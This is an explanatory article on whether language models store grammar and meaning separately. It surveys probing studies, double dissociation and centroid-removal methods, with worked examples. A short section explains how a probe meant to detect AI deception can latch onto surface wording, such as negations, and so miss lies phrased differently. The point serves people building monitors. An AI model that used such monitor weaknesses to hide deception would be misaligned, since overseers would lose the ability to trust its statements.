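# Separating grammar from meaning inside the layers of language models

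## What it would mean for grammar and meaning to be separate in a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, mostly without labelling the nouns or explaining what the sentences mean. The models still write grammatical prose that makes sense, so their internal numbers must carry information about both grammar and meaning. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, includes the study of whether these two kinds of information sit in different places inside the model or are mixed together. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a place.

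### Tokens, layers and directions

A model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a hidden vector, a list of numbers with several thousand entries in a large model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes a correction for every token and adds it to that token's hidden vector. Part of the correction comes from attention heads, small components that bring in information from other tokens. The rest comes from a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden vector into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, an early layer's contribution remains unless a later layer cancels it.

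Each entry of the hidden vector is a unit (some papers call it a neuron). Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) point out in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* that the architecture gives units no preset role. Later layers mostly work with weighted sums of many units, so a piece of information can lie along a direction, which is a line through the space of hidden vectors that need not line up with any unit. Several directions together span a subspace.

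Suppose, for example, that a hidden vector has only two units and must encode two facts: *n*, which is +1 when the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, and *t*, which is +1 when the sentence is about finance and −1 when it is about sport. The model could store *n* in unit 1 and *t* in unit 2, but it could just as well store *n* + *t* in unit 1 and *n* − *t* in unit 2. In the second case, a plural sentence about finance has the vector (2, 0), a singular one about sport (−2, 0), a plural one about sport (0, 2) and a singular one about finance (0, −2). Neither unit alone encodes number or topic, but the sum of the units always equals 2*n* and their difference always equals 2*t*, so both facts can be recovered, each along its own direction.

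Suppose we want to delete the plural from (2, 0). Setting unit 1 to zero gives (0, 0), which removes both grammatical number and topic. We can instead subtract from the vector **h** its component along the direction **d** = (1, 1), which is (**h**·**d** / |**d**|²)**d**. This gives (1, −1). The sum is now zero, so the number is removed, but the difference is still 2, which keeps the topic.

### Syntax and semantics

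Syntax is the structure of a sentence, which includes its word classes, word order, agreement, and which word depends on which. Semantics is its meaning. Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) gives the standard demonstration that the two can be separated. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" makes no sense, but English speakers accept it as a sentence, and they reject the same words in reverse order. A string of words can also be understandable but ungrammatical. Adger (2017), in *The Autonomy of Syntax*, repeats Chomsky's example "The child seems sleeping", which anybody can interpret by analogy with "The book seems interesting" but which is not grammatical English.

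Experiments on models need many such contrasts, so they use stand-ins. The usual stand-in for meaning is a paraphrase. Acevedo and colleagues pair "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care", which has a different structure but nearly the same meaning. For syntax, they pair the same sentence with "We can barely see the stars", which has the same sequence of word classes but an unrelated meaning. Other studies use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself".

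The stand-ins are imperfect. Two sentences can have the same sequence of word classes but different structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the phrase "with a spoon" describes the eating, while in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" describes the twist. Acevedo and colleagues give this example, but report that each sequence they used tended to have a single structure.

### The dispute in linguistics

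Linguists have argued since the 1950s about whether syntax is a separate system. Cheng, in *The autonomy of syntax*, quotes William Croft's definition of the autonomy hypothesis, which holds that the syntactic part of a grammar is independent and largely self-contained with respect to meaning and the uses of language in discourse. Chomsky and the generative tradition defend the hypothesis. Functionalists, including Croft and Adele Goldberg, regard form and meaning as entangled. Most functionalists grant that some grammatical facts are arbitrary, but they dispute that syntax is self-contained.

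For Adger, syntax is autonomous if it can't be reduced to meaning or to the statistics of word sequences, however closely it interacts with meaning. One piece of evidence is that near-synonyms can differ in their syntax. "Anson likes Lilly" has a passive, "Lilly is liked by Anson", but "Anson is fond of Lilly" has none. Another piece of evidence comes from pronouns. In "No woman denies that she has written a best selling novel", *she* can stand for each woman in turn. That reading is lost in "A man who no woman likes denies that she has written a best selling ...", which Adger attributes to the position of "no woman" in the structure.

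In *Constructions* (2003), Goldberg discusses sentence patterns that carry meaning of their own. "Liza bought a book for Zach" can mean that Liza did Zach a favour because he was too busy to buy a present for a third person. "Liza bought Zach a book" can only mean that Liza intended Zach to have it. No single word supplies the idea of giving, so it must come from the pattern. The pattern also places a condition on meaning, because the recipient has to be something that can receive. "Liza sent Stan a book" is therefore fine, while "Liza sent storage a book" is odd. On Goldberg's account, all of grammar consists of such pairings of form and function. In *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models*, Goldberg describes a construction as a cluster of imperfect memory traces that align in a high-dimensional space because they share form, function and context.

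If a model stored language in Goldberg's way, we would expect to find clusters in which form and meaning vary together, and a clean separation would be surprising. Autonomy suggests that the two can be separated, though perhaps not symmetrically. If meaning builds on structure, as Adger holds, then damaging the structure should impair meaning more than damaging meaning impairs structure. But these are theories of what people know, and a network could follow every rule of an autonomous grammar while storing that grammar mixed together with meaning.

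The dispute also affects the experiments, because if Goldberg is right, a paraphrase with a different structure never has quite the same meaning. Some phenomena don't belong clearly to either grammar or meaning. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformer models, places pronoun reference, quantifiers and words like "ever" on the border between syntax and semantics. On a standard set of English minimal pairs, the median model scored above 85% on every type of agreement and below 75% on these border phenomena. Studies that test only agreement therefore cover only the part of grammar that is easiest to distinguish from meaning.

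### Five senses of "separate"

Researchers have looked for the division in five kinds of place.

| Place | Grammar and meaning are separate if … |
|---|---|
| Layer | some layers carry grammar and other layers carry meaning |
| Unit | the units that carry grammar and the units that carry meaning have no members in common |
| Subspace | grammar varies along one group of directions and meaning along another, whatever units those directions run through |
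| Circuit | the components and connections that are enough for a grammatical task differ from those that are enough for a task about meaning |
| SAE feature | in a learned list of directions, each entry responds to grammar or to meaning and never to both |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each hidden vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature.

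These claims are largely independent. The two-unit example above can be separated by subspace but not by unit, and Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, report the same combination in real networks. The reverse cannot occur, because each unit is a direction, so any division by units is also a division by subspaces.

Separation by layer is different from separation by direction. A model might work out the grammar of a sentence in its early layers and the meaning in its middle layers. Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, the vectors in the middle layers would then hold both, perhaps along the same directions. Or a model might represent both grammar and meaning in every layer but keep them in perpendicular subspaces.

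SAE features can be pure even when grammar and meaning don't have separate subspaces, because the learned list of features is usually much longer than the hidden vector. If the vector has 4,000 units and the list has 32,000 features, more than 4,000 features could respond purely to grammar and point in enough different directions to fill the whole space. No subspace would then be left for meaning alone, even if every feature were pure. Features can also be mixed when the subspaces are separate. Suppose number and topic each have a clean direction, but plural subjects appear mostly in financial text. An SAE is trained to represent each vector with few features, so it may learn a single feature for "plural and financial" instead of using two.

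Circuits concern the route a computation takes through the model, while the other senses of separation concern how the model stores information, though this is only partly true of layers. Two circuits can run through the same layers and units but use different directions.

### What the methods can establish

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a token's word class, from hidden vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that layer, but not that the model uses it. Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of 147 probing studies reported recovering syntactic information, with little difference between easy and hard phenomena, even though the models' performance on those phenomena differs clearly. The probes were evidently measuring something other than how well a model can use grammar.

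In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal numbers and measure the effect. The most common kind is ablation, which removes some of those numbers. Interventions can show that a part of the model matters to its behaviour, but only 19% of the work reviewed by Graichen and colleagues used them. Almost any damage to a model worsens its performance, so the effect needs to be compared with a baseline. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) makes this comparison using randomly chosen units. Ablating the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by an average of 7.61% across seven models, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. The drop from ablating the most responsive units ranged from 0.76% in one model to 20.91% in another.

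Comparison with a baseline can also weaken the evidence that part of a model handles grammar. Earlier work identified four attention heads in GPT-2 that consistently link verbs to their subjects. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that interfering with heads of this kind affected grammatical predictions significantly more than interfering with random heads on only one of two measures.

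Dictionary learning, of which the SAE is the main example, finds candidate directions without researchers specifying what to look for, so it can reveal distinctions they hadn't thought to probe for. But a direction's label is an interpretation of the texts that activate it, and researchers still have to intervene on the direction to test whether it affects the model's behavior.

### Double dissociation as the standard of proof

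Suppose that ablating part A of a model ruins subject-verb agreement but leaves paraphrase recognition intact. This suggests that the model handles grammar and meaning separately, but agreement may simply be more fragile and fail first under any damage. To rule that out, one needs a part B whose ablation harms paraphrase recognition but not agreement. The two results together are called a double dissociation.

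Double dissociation comes from the study of brain injury. The textbook case, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* also cites, compares patients with damage to Broca's area, who have trouble producing speech, with patients with damage to Wernicke's area, who have trouble understanding it. Saha and colleagues call double dissociation the "gold standard" for showing that a system has separable parts, and argue for applying it to subspaces as well as to single units. By this standard, the unit ablations above provide at most half of the evidence needed, because lower accuracy on grammar does not show whether the same units also serve meaning.

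The cognitive scientist Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for discovering modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks whose components are not separable in any strong sense.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares two ways of disturbing a language model's hidden vectors by the same distance: turning them and changing their length. Turning did about 42 times as much damage to the model's general prediction of text. Changing the length did more damage to subject-verb agreement. At one strength, it reduced accuracy by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for turning. This is the required crossed pattern, but length and direction are two aspects of the same vector, so separating them would not divide the model into a grammar part and a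 remainder.

A double dissociation is strong evidence that two abilities depend on different things, but weaker evidence about what those things are. The strength of the evidence also depends on what the experimenter measures. Many studies of language models test what a classifier or a similarity search can still recover after an ablation. This is easier than testing what the model then writes, but it provides weaker evidence.

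### Why the question matters for safety

Developers would like to monitor models for deception, and an obvious approach is to train a probe on hidden vectors from honest and deceptive statements. If the deceptive statements in the dataset happen to contain more negations or longer subordinate clauses, the probe can reach a perfect score by detecting those features instead of deception. It will then miss lies that are worded differently and flag honest sentences that share the features, and neither problem will show up in its original test score.

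How much a developer can do about this depends on which kind of separation holds. If grammar keeps to a known subspace, the developer can remove that subspace before training the detector and see whether it can still spot deception. If grammar and meaning only peak at different layers, the developer can choose the layer carefully, but the vector there will still contain both. Editing a model is difficult for the same reason, since deleting a direction to make the model less harmful may also damage its verb agreement.

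## Reading grammar and meaning off each layer with probes

To find where in a model a noun's hidden vector shows whether the noun is singular or plural, we can run a few thousand labelled sentences through the model, save the noun's vector at every layer, and train a separate probe for each layer. A plot of the probes' accuracy against depth is called a layer profile. Claims that some layers carry grammar and others meaning are mostly based on comparing the layer profiles of different properties.

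### Training and scoring a probe

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, follow a typical procedure. They take sentences with grammatical annotations and use 70% of the data to train the probe, 10% to choose its settings and 20% to test it. The accuracy is the share of test words that the probe labels correctly. Their simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix **W**, which gives one score for each possible label, and picks the label with the highest score. Let the rows of **X** be the hidden vectors of the training words, and let each row of **Y** have a 1 in the column of the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The matrix is then

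**W** = (**X**ᵀ**X** + λ**I**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**Y**,

where **I** is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that stops the entries of **W** from growing too large. Each column of **W** is a direction in the space of hidden vectors, so a linear probe does well when the property lies along a few directions. A small neural network can also pick up information that has a more complicated shape. If the network clearly beats the linear probe, the information is present but harder to get at.

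A high score can mislead, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise words. Nearly every occurrence of "rabbit" is a noun, so a probe could identify the word and output its usual class without detecting anything grammatical. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "rabbit" might always have label 7. These labels follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can only learn them by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

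Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on word classes and 70% on the control task, while a neural network scores 96% and 92%. The network is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 4 points compared with 25 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the vectors encode word class. Li and Subramani found linear probes to be more selective than neural networks, as Hewitt and Liang had in an older model. However, control tasks don't show whether a probe is detecting a correlated property instead, like the deception probe that detects negations.

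### The order of layers in BERT

The best-known layer profiles come from BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in blanked-out words, so unlike models that write text, it can use the words on both sides of a blank. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) compared BERT's layers with the stages of older language software, which first assigned word classes, then worked out sentence structure, and then determined who did what to whom.

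To compare such different tasks, they used a common format called edge probing. The probe receives the hidden vectors of one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For word class, one word is enough. For a grammatical dependency, the probe might receive the vectors for "chased" and "mice", for example, and the correct label would be "object". For coreference, it receives the vectors for two expressions and predicts whether they refer to the same thing. The probe never receives the vectors of the other words, so any information it detects about the rest of the sentence must have reached these vectors through BERT's layers.

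Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. One was to give the probe a weighted average of all the layers,

**h** = γ(*s*₀**h**₀ + *s*₁**h**₁ + … + *s*ₙ**h**ₙ),

where **h**ₖ is the token's vector at layer *k*, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights *s*ₖ are positive and add up to 1. Training sets the weights along with the rest of the probe. A large *s*ₖ suggests that layer *k* is useful for the task, and the sum of *k* × *s*ₖ gives the "centre of gravity" of the task.

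The other method was cumulative. They trained one probe with access to layer 0 only, another with layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from layer *k* is Δₖ = Scoreₖ − Scoreₖ₋₁, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = (1Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ + … + *n*Δₙ) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ).

On average, word classes came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Individual sentences did not always keep to this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Once the probes labelled it as the thing being "smoked", the place label changed to organisation, meaning the sports team. In a sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview", probes on the early layers labelled "today" as an ordinary noun and a date. Probes on later layers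 labelled "china today" as a proper name and as the one doing the blacking out. Here even the word class, which comes earliest on average, changed along with information about meaning. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT can revise its lower-level analysis in light of higher-level information.

The average order is less certain than it looks. Niu, Lu and Penn reanalysed the published results in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and found that the two measures disagree. The expected layer correlates at 0.933 with the order of the old pipeline, but the centre of gravity correlates at only 0.319, which is not statistically significant with eight tasks. They also found that gains on the later tasks were spread more evenly over the layers, which raises the expected layer even if nothing special happens near the top.

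Suppose, for example, that one task gains 10 points at layer 1 and nothing afterwards, so its expected layer is 1. Another task also gains 10 points at layer 1, plus 0.2 points at each of the other 23 layers. Its expected layer is 69.8/14.6, or about 4.8, even though more than two thirds of its gain comes from layer 1. BERT's real profiles look somewhat like this. All eight tasks had their largest gain within the first four layers, and six of them had it in the first.

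Niu and colleagues also re-examined *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019), which had placed surface properties such as sentence length in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. They ranked its ten tasks by best-performing layer and compared this ranking with the predicted order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. The correlation was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the surface tasks. Four of the five semantic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9 of 12, the same range as the syntactic tasks. The fifth, detecting a word that had been swapped for an odd one, peaked at layer 12. Their own probe, which weighted the layers separately for each sentence, gave similar correlations of 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

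The tasks labelled semantic included tense and the number of the subject, and Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that these are arguably grammatical. So the overlap doesn't prove that grammar and meaning share layers, but the original study didn't show that they use different ones either. Niu and colleagues call the evidence for a pipeline "at best, inconclusive". They consider it equally possible that surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. An earlier review, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), had already pointed out that two findings directly conflict. Tenney and colleagues found word classes early in BERT, while another group found that the middle layers were best for them.

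### Sentence structure as distance

Each of the tasks above involves only one or two stretches of text. In 2019, Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which is designed to recover the structure of a whole sentence. It uses dependency trees, in which each word except the main one links to the word it depends on. In "The cat chased mice", the links are The–cat, cat–chased and chased–mice. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them, so "The" and "mice" are three links apart.

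The probe is a matrix **B** that maps the hidden vectors into a smaller space. Its prediction for the distance between words *i* and *j* is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = |**B**(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)|²,

the squared length of the difference between the two vectors after the mapping. Training adjusts **B** until these predictions come as close as possible to the tree distances, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence. Squaring makes an exact fit possible, because every link can have a perpendicular direction of its own. Put "chased" at (0, 0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0, 0), "The" at (1, 1, 0) and "mice" at (0, 0, 1). The squared distance between "The" and "mice" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, as it should be, and the other pairs work out too.

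Researchers recover a tree from the predicted distances by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. They then calculate the share of links in the annotated tree that the probe found. If a probe scores well, some subspace of the hidden vectors has a geometry that roughly matches sentence structure. *A Primer in BERTology* reports that BERT's middle layers gave the best results, with layers 6 to 9 best in the 12-layer version and 14 to 19 in the 24-layer version.

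Newer models also have this geometry, but only approximately. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT. The probes found syntactic links more accurately than distances between the raw hidden vectors did, and far more accurately than a baseline that used only word distance. They did much worse when the linked words were further apart. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points once the two words were three positions apart. For links ten levels deep in the syntax tree, the probes did no better than the raw vectors.

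Even one short phrase between the subject and the verb caused errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link the verb to the adjacent noun "cat" as well as to "mouse". The errors were more common when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, so that the verb could agree with either. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the training data contain mostly links between neighbouring words and that the models themselves may represent the structure imperfectly. Because they used only one layer per model, their study provides no evidence about the order of layers.

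### Testing the probes on nonsense

In ordinary sentences, the meanings of words give many clues to structure. If a sentence contains "eat" and "apple", the apple is probably what is being eaten, wherever the word appears. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested how much probes rely on such clues by taking the meaning out of the words. They named their test sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". In the poem's phrase "the slithy toves", a reader can tell that "slithy" is an adjective and "toves" a plural noun without knowing what either means.

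They started with a database of one-syllable English pseudowords, strings that look like English words but have no meaning. They added regular endings to a vetted selection, which gave 1,361 forms. In the test portion of an annotated collection of web text, they then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords of the same grammatical type, such as a plural noun for a plural noun. They kept words like "the" and "of" and left the annotated trees unchanged. A probe that responds only to syntax should therefore score the same on the original and altered text.

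They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). One, the perceptron probe, learns to predict distances that yield the correct tree. On the nonsense sentences, the share of links it found correctly fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. It still beat all the baselines, and for BERT it beat a probe given only a fixed vector for each word and the word's position by 20.4 points.

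The structural probe did worse. Its score here was the correlation between predicted and true distances, and the baseline was the most typical tree for a sentence of the given length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the baselines, including the 0.584 obtained by linking every word to its neighbour.

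Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude from this that the models lack syntax, because the probes may be at fault. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, where they could have learned to use clues from meaning. A fair test would also train them on nonsense, but there were not enough pseudowords available. Even a perfect score would not have proved that the models have syntax, because the probes ignore the direction and type of each link. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this simplified kind, compared with more than a billion when links have directions and labels.

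The drop probably has more than one cause. Pseudowords lack meaning, but they are also rare or absent in the model's training data, so its hidden vectors for them may be poor in every respect. Diego-Simón and colleagues partly separate these causes. They found that how predictable a real word was in its context made almost no difference to the probe. So surprise alone seems unlikely to explain the Jabberwocky result, though a surprising real word still has a familiar meaning and a usual word class, which a pseudoword doesn't.

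### Predicting the hidden vector from the sentence

Another way to separate grammar from its correlates is to reverse the prediction. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predict the hidden vector from a description of the word and its place in the sentence, rather than predicting the word class from the hidden vector. They call this an encoding probe. They measure its error by the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden vectors that the prediction misses. If leaving out the grammatical part of the description increases the unexplained variance, grammar accounts for something in the vectors that the rest of the description does not.

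For BERT, the researchers used about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. The word part of the description was a fixed vector for each word from fastText, an older system that ignores context. The grammatical part consisted of word class, dependency type, depth in the tree, position in the sentence and sentence length. Leaving out the word part made the results worse than leaving out the grammatical part at every layer, but leaving out either one always made them worse. Word identity alone therefore doesn't explain the grammar that ordinary probes find in BERT.

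The size of grammar's share is harder to interpret because, as Shen and colleagues warn, it depends on how rich each description is. They therefore advise caution in ranking grammar and vocabulary. Counting word position and sentence length as grammatical features is also questionable, since a jumbled list of words has both. Some of the contribution credited to syntax may simply reflect a word's position. The method also has no separate measure of the whole sentence's meaning, so it compares grammar with vocabulary rather than with semantics as a whole.

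The study's speech experiments show that a probe can easily read information that makes up only a small part of a layer's vectors. After the researchers trained a speech model further to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover individual speech sounds from its top layers with reasonable accuracy. But leaving the speech sounds out of the description barely affected how well it predicted those layers' vectors, which consisted almost entirely of information about the speaker.

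### The layer order in newer models

Much of the evidence on layers still comes from BERT. In a review by Graichen and colleagues, BERT and its variants account for 58% of all results. The review also looks at 56 probing studies that report where syntactic information was easiest to recover, and the most common answer was the middle layers. These studies typically describe the middle layers as having more syntactic information than the others, but the other layers may still have a good deal of it. Studies also differ in where they draw the boundary between "middle" and "upper" layers.

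Li and Subramani provide the broadest re-test on newer models. They examined 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in up to six languages. They asked whether models group "walked" with "walk", another form of the same word, or with "jumped", which has the same grammatical form. They used one set of probes to identify a word's dictionary form and another to identify its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

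Linear probes identified a word's dictionary form with 80 to 100% accuracy in the first layers and became steadily less accurate with depth. In one variant of BERT, accuracy fell from about 90% to 30%, and for Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%. Accuracy fell less for neural-network probes, so some of the information was still present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Linear probes recovered inflection, by contrast, with 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer of nearly every model, though accuracy was somewhat lower for Turkish.

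This doesn't fit a sequence from grammar to meaning. The property closer to meaning, which word it is, was easiest to read in the lowest layers, and the grammatical property didn't peak at any particular layer. But neither task tests the older claim, which was about the meaning of sentences and the links between words. A word's identity enters the model with its token and may fade in the later layers as they shift to predicting the next token. The meaning of a sentence has to develop from the combination of its words, so it could still become easier to read through the middle layers. And unlike a link between distant words, inflection is often visible in a word's ending.

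Probe accuracy for links between words does peak later, though seldom near the top layers. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on every layer of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the best layer was usually in the first half. Li and Subramani also cite He and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-2 captures syntactic structure within the first third of its layers, and that phenomena between syntax and semantics were harder to decode than pure syntax. Acevedo and colleagues get a layer profile without training a probe, by averaging the vectors of sentences that share a structure or a meaning.

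The newer results support a gradual build-up better than a sequence of separate stages. Simple grammatical properties are readable almost from the first layer, and relations between words become most readable somewhat later. None of these studies found a layer where grammar ends and meaning begins.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If structural probes measure a model's grammatical ability, then models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on their 32 models, measuring mistakes with BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. To reduce the influence of word meaning on the probes, they subtracted each word's initial vector from its vectors at later layers.

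They found no significant relationship across the whole collection. Differences in the structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, and two other kinds of syntactic probe did no better. Only one of the 13 phenomena in BLiMP showed a significant link, the agreement of words like "herself" with the words they refer back to. The researchers are wary even of this link, because a control probe they designed to ignore syntax predicted accuracy on a different phenomenon, irregular word forms.

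With only 32 models, the comparison across models could easily miss a weak relationship, so the researchers also looked at individual sentences. They used two difficult sets of sentence pairs on subject–verb agreement and two on displaced phrases (as in questions where "what" stands far from its verb). In each set, they picked out the link that seems essential for getting the pair right, which for agreement is the link between the subject and its verb. They counted a disagreement when the probe found the link but the model chose the wrong sentence, or the reverse. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model disagreed on about 40 to 60% of the pairs for most models, roughly as often as two unrelated coin tosses would.

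A model can often solve a minimal pair without a full analysis of the sentence. To choose between "themselves" and "herself" after "Many girls insulted", it only has to detect that "girls" is plural. This would explain why a model can score well on BLiMP without good trees. It less easily explains why recovering the essential link itself was so little help in predicting the model's choice. Perhaps the model keeps the information it uses for agreement somewhere the structural probe doesn't measure, or in a form that doesn't resemble distances in a tree. Either way, researchers who want to know how well a model handles a construction should test its behaviour on it directly.

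### What a layer profile can establish

No layer adds information about the sentence, because its structure can already be worked out from the sequence of tokens. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues made this argument against a naive reading of probes in 2020, and Niu and colleagues take it up. The layers change how easily a given type of probe can extract the information from a given token's vector. A rising profile shows that the model has made a property more accessible, for instance by moving information about a distant subject into the vector of its verb. The profile reflects a real fact about the model, but it also depends on the probe. When Li and Subramani replaced their linear probes for inflection with random forests, which combine many decision trees, the flat profile became a declining one, although the hidden vectors were the same.

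It is therefore safest to compare the same property at different layers, using the same probe and a control task. Even then, small differences are weak evidence. In the BERT study that placed semantics at the top, accuracy on tense differed by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11. Comparing scores for two different properties is riskier, because the tasks may differ in difficulty and number of labels. Scores of 95% for word class and 70% for topic, for example, would not show that a layer is mainly grammatical.

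The earlier two-unit vector shows how a model can leave readable information unused. Suppose that all later layers respond only to the difference between the units, which encodes topic. A linear probe will still read grammatical number from their sum with perfect accuracy, but reversing the encoded number of every subject would not change the model's output. Unused information can be a by-product of other computations, or it can remain because an early layer used it and no later layer removed it. Probes for truth can also detect information that the model does not use, and so can probes of SAE features rather than whole hidden vectors.

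Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. Karim Lasri and colleagues carried one out on grammatical number in BERT in 2022. According to Li and Subramani's summary, BERT relies on a linear encoding of number when it makes verbs agree. It also encodes grammatical number for nouns and verbs in separate subspaces, which a layer profile would not show.

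## Splitting a sentence vector into a grammar part and a meaning part

Researchers can try to split a hidden vector into three parts instead of reading a property off it with a probe. One part depends on the sentence's structure, another depends on its meaning, and the third is the remainder. They can then delete the structure or meaning part and check whether the other remains intact, which comes closer to a double dissociation than a layer profile does. Some researchers find the parts by averaging the vectors of matched sentences, while others train a transformation to separate them.

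### Averaging matched sentences

If many sentences share a structure and nothing else, their average vector should keep what the structure contributes and lose the rest. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, used this idea to extract grammar from GPT-2. They treat the vector of a sentence *w* as a sum,

**h**(*w*) = **g** + **z**(*w*),

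where **g** is the same for every sentence with that structure and **z**(*w*) is everything else. If the **z** vectors are independent and scatter around zero, the average over many sentences approaches **g**. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, so an average of ten still contains stray material about a third (1/√10) the size of a typical **z**.

For each sentence in a collection of spoken stories, the researchers replaced the words with random others of the same word class and grammatical role, corrected the grammar automatically, and kept the ten versions whose syntax trees best matched the original. They then averaged the GPT-2 vectors of these versions. Linear probes could recover word class and depth in the tree from the averages, but not how frequent the words were or what kind of thing they referred to. The probes could recover these last two properties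 from the ordinary GPT-2 vectors.

This scheme treats meaning as whatever remains after subtracting the average. Caucheteux and colleagues admit that this is coarse, because it counts emotional tone and style as meaning. Acevedo and colleagues instead compute a separate average for meaning. They mainly study DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, using 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words generated by Gemini. The sentences follow 96 templates, each a sequence of word classes such as pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun.

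The syntax centroid of a sentence is the average vector of other sentences with the same template. For "We must carefully observe the rules", these include "You could neatly arrange the items" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers". The semantic centroid is the average vector of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. This average excludes the English original and its English paraphrase because the experiments compare those two, and including either would make the removal look more effective than it is.

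Averaging translations only works if a model represents the same content similarly in different languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) offers support for this, reporting that translations of a sentence have more similar hidden vectors than unrelated sentences do, especially in the middle layers. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) also offers support. It reports that adding a direction extracted from prompts that translate English words into one language often made plausible translations in several languages more likely. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) uses averaging to isolate the language instead of the content. It averages parallel texts across languages to estimate their shared content, subtracts this from the average for each language, and uses the remainder to steer a model to write in that language.

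### Removing a centroid

Acevedo and colleagues delete the grammar of a sentence vector **x** by subtracting the component of **x** along the syntax centroid **s**, (**x**·**s** / |**s**|²)**s**. This is the same operation that removed the plural from the two-unit vector earlier. They delete meaning the same way, using the semantic centroid **t** instead of **s**.

Suppose that a sentence has the vector **x** = (3, 1, 2) and that three other sentences with the same template have the vectors (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, −2) and (1, 3, 1). Their average is the syntax centroid, **s** = (2, 2, 0). Two translations of the sentence have the vectors (3, −2, 1) and (1, −2, −1), and their average is the semantic centroid, **t** = (2, −2, 0). Since **x**·**s** and |**s**|² both equal 8, removing the grammar subtracts **s** from **x** and leaves (1, −1, 2). Since **x**·**t** = 4 and |**t**|² = 8, removing the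 meaning subtracts half of **t** from **x** and leaves (2, 2, 2). This last vector has the same component along **s** as **x** does, because **s** and **t** are perpendicular. If they had pointed in similar directions, removing the meaning would also have removed some of the grammar.

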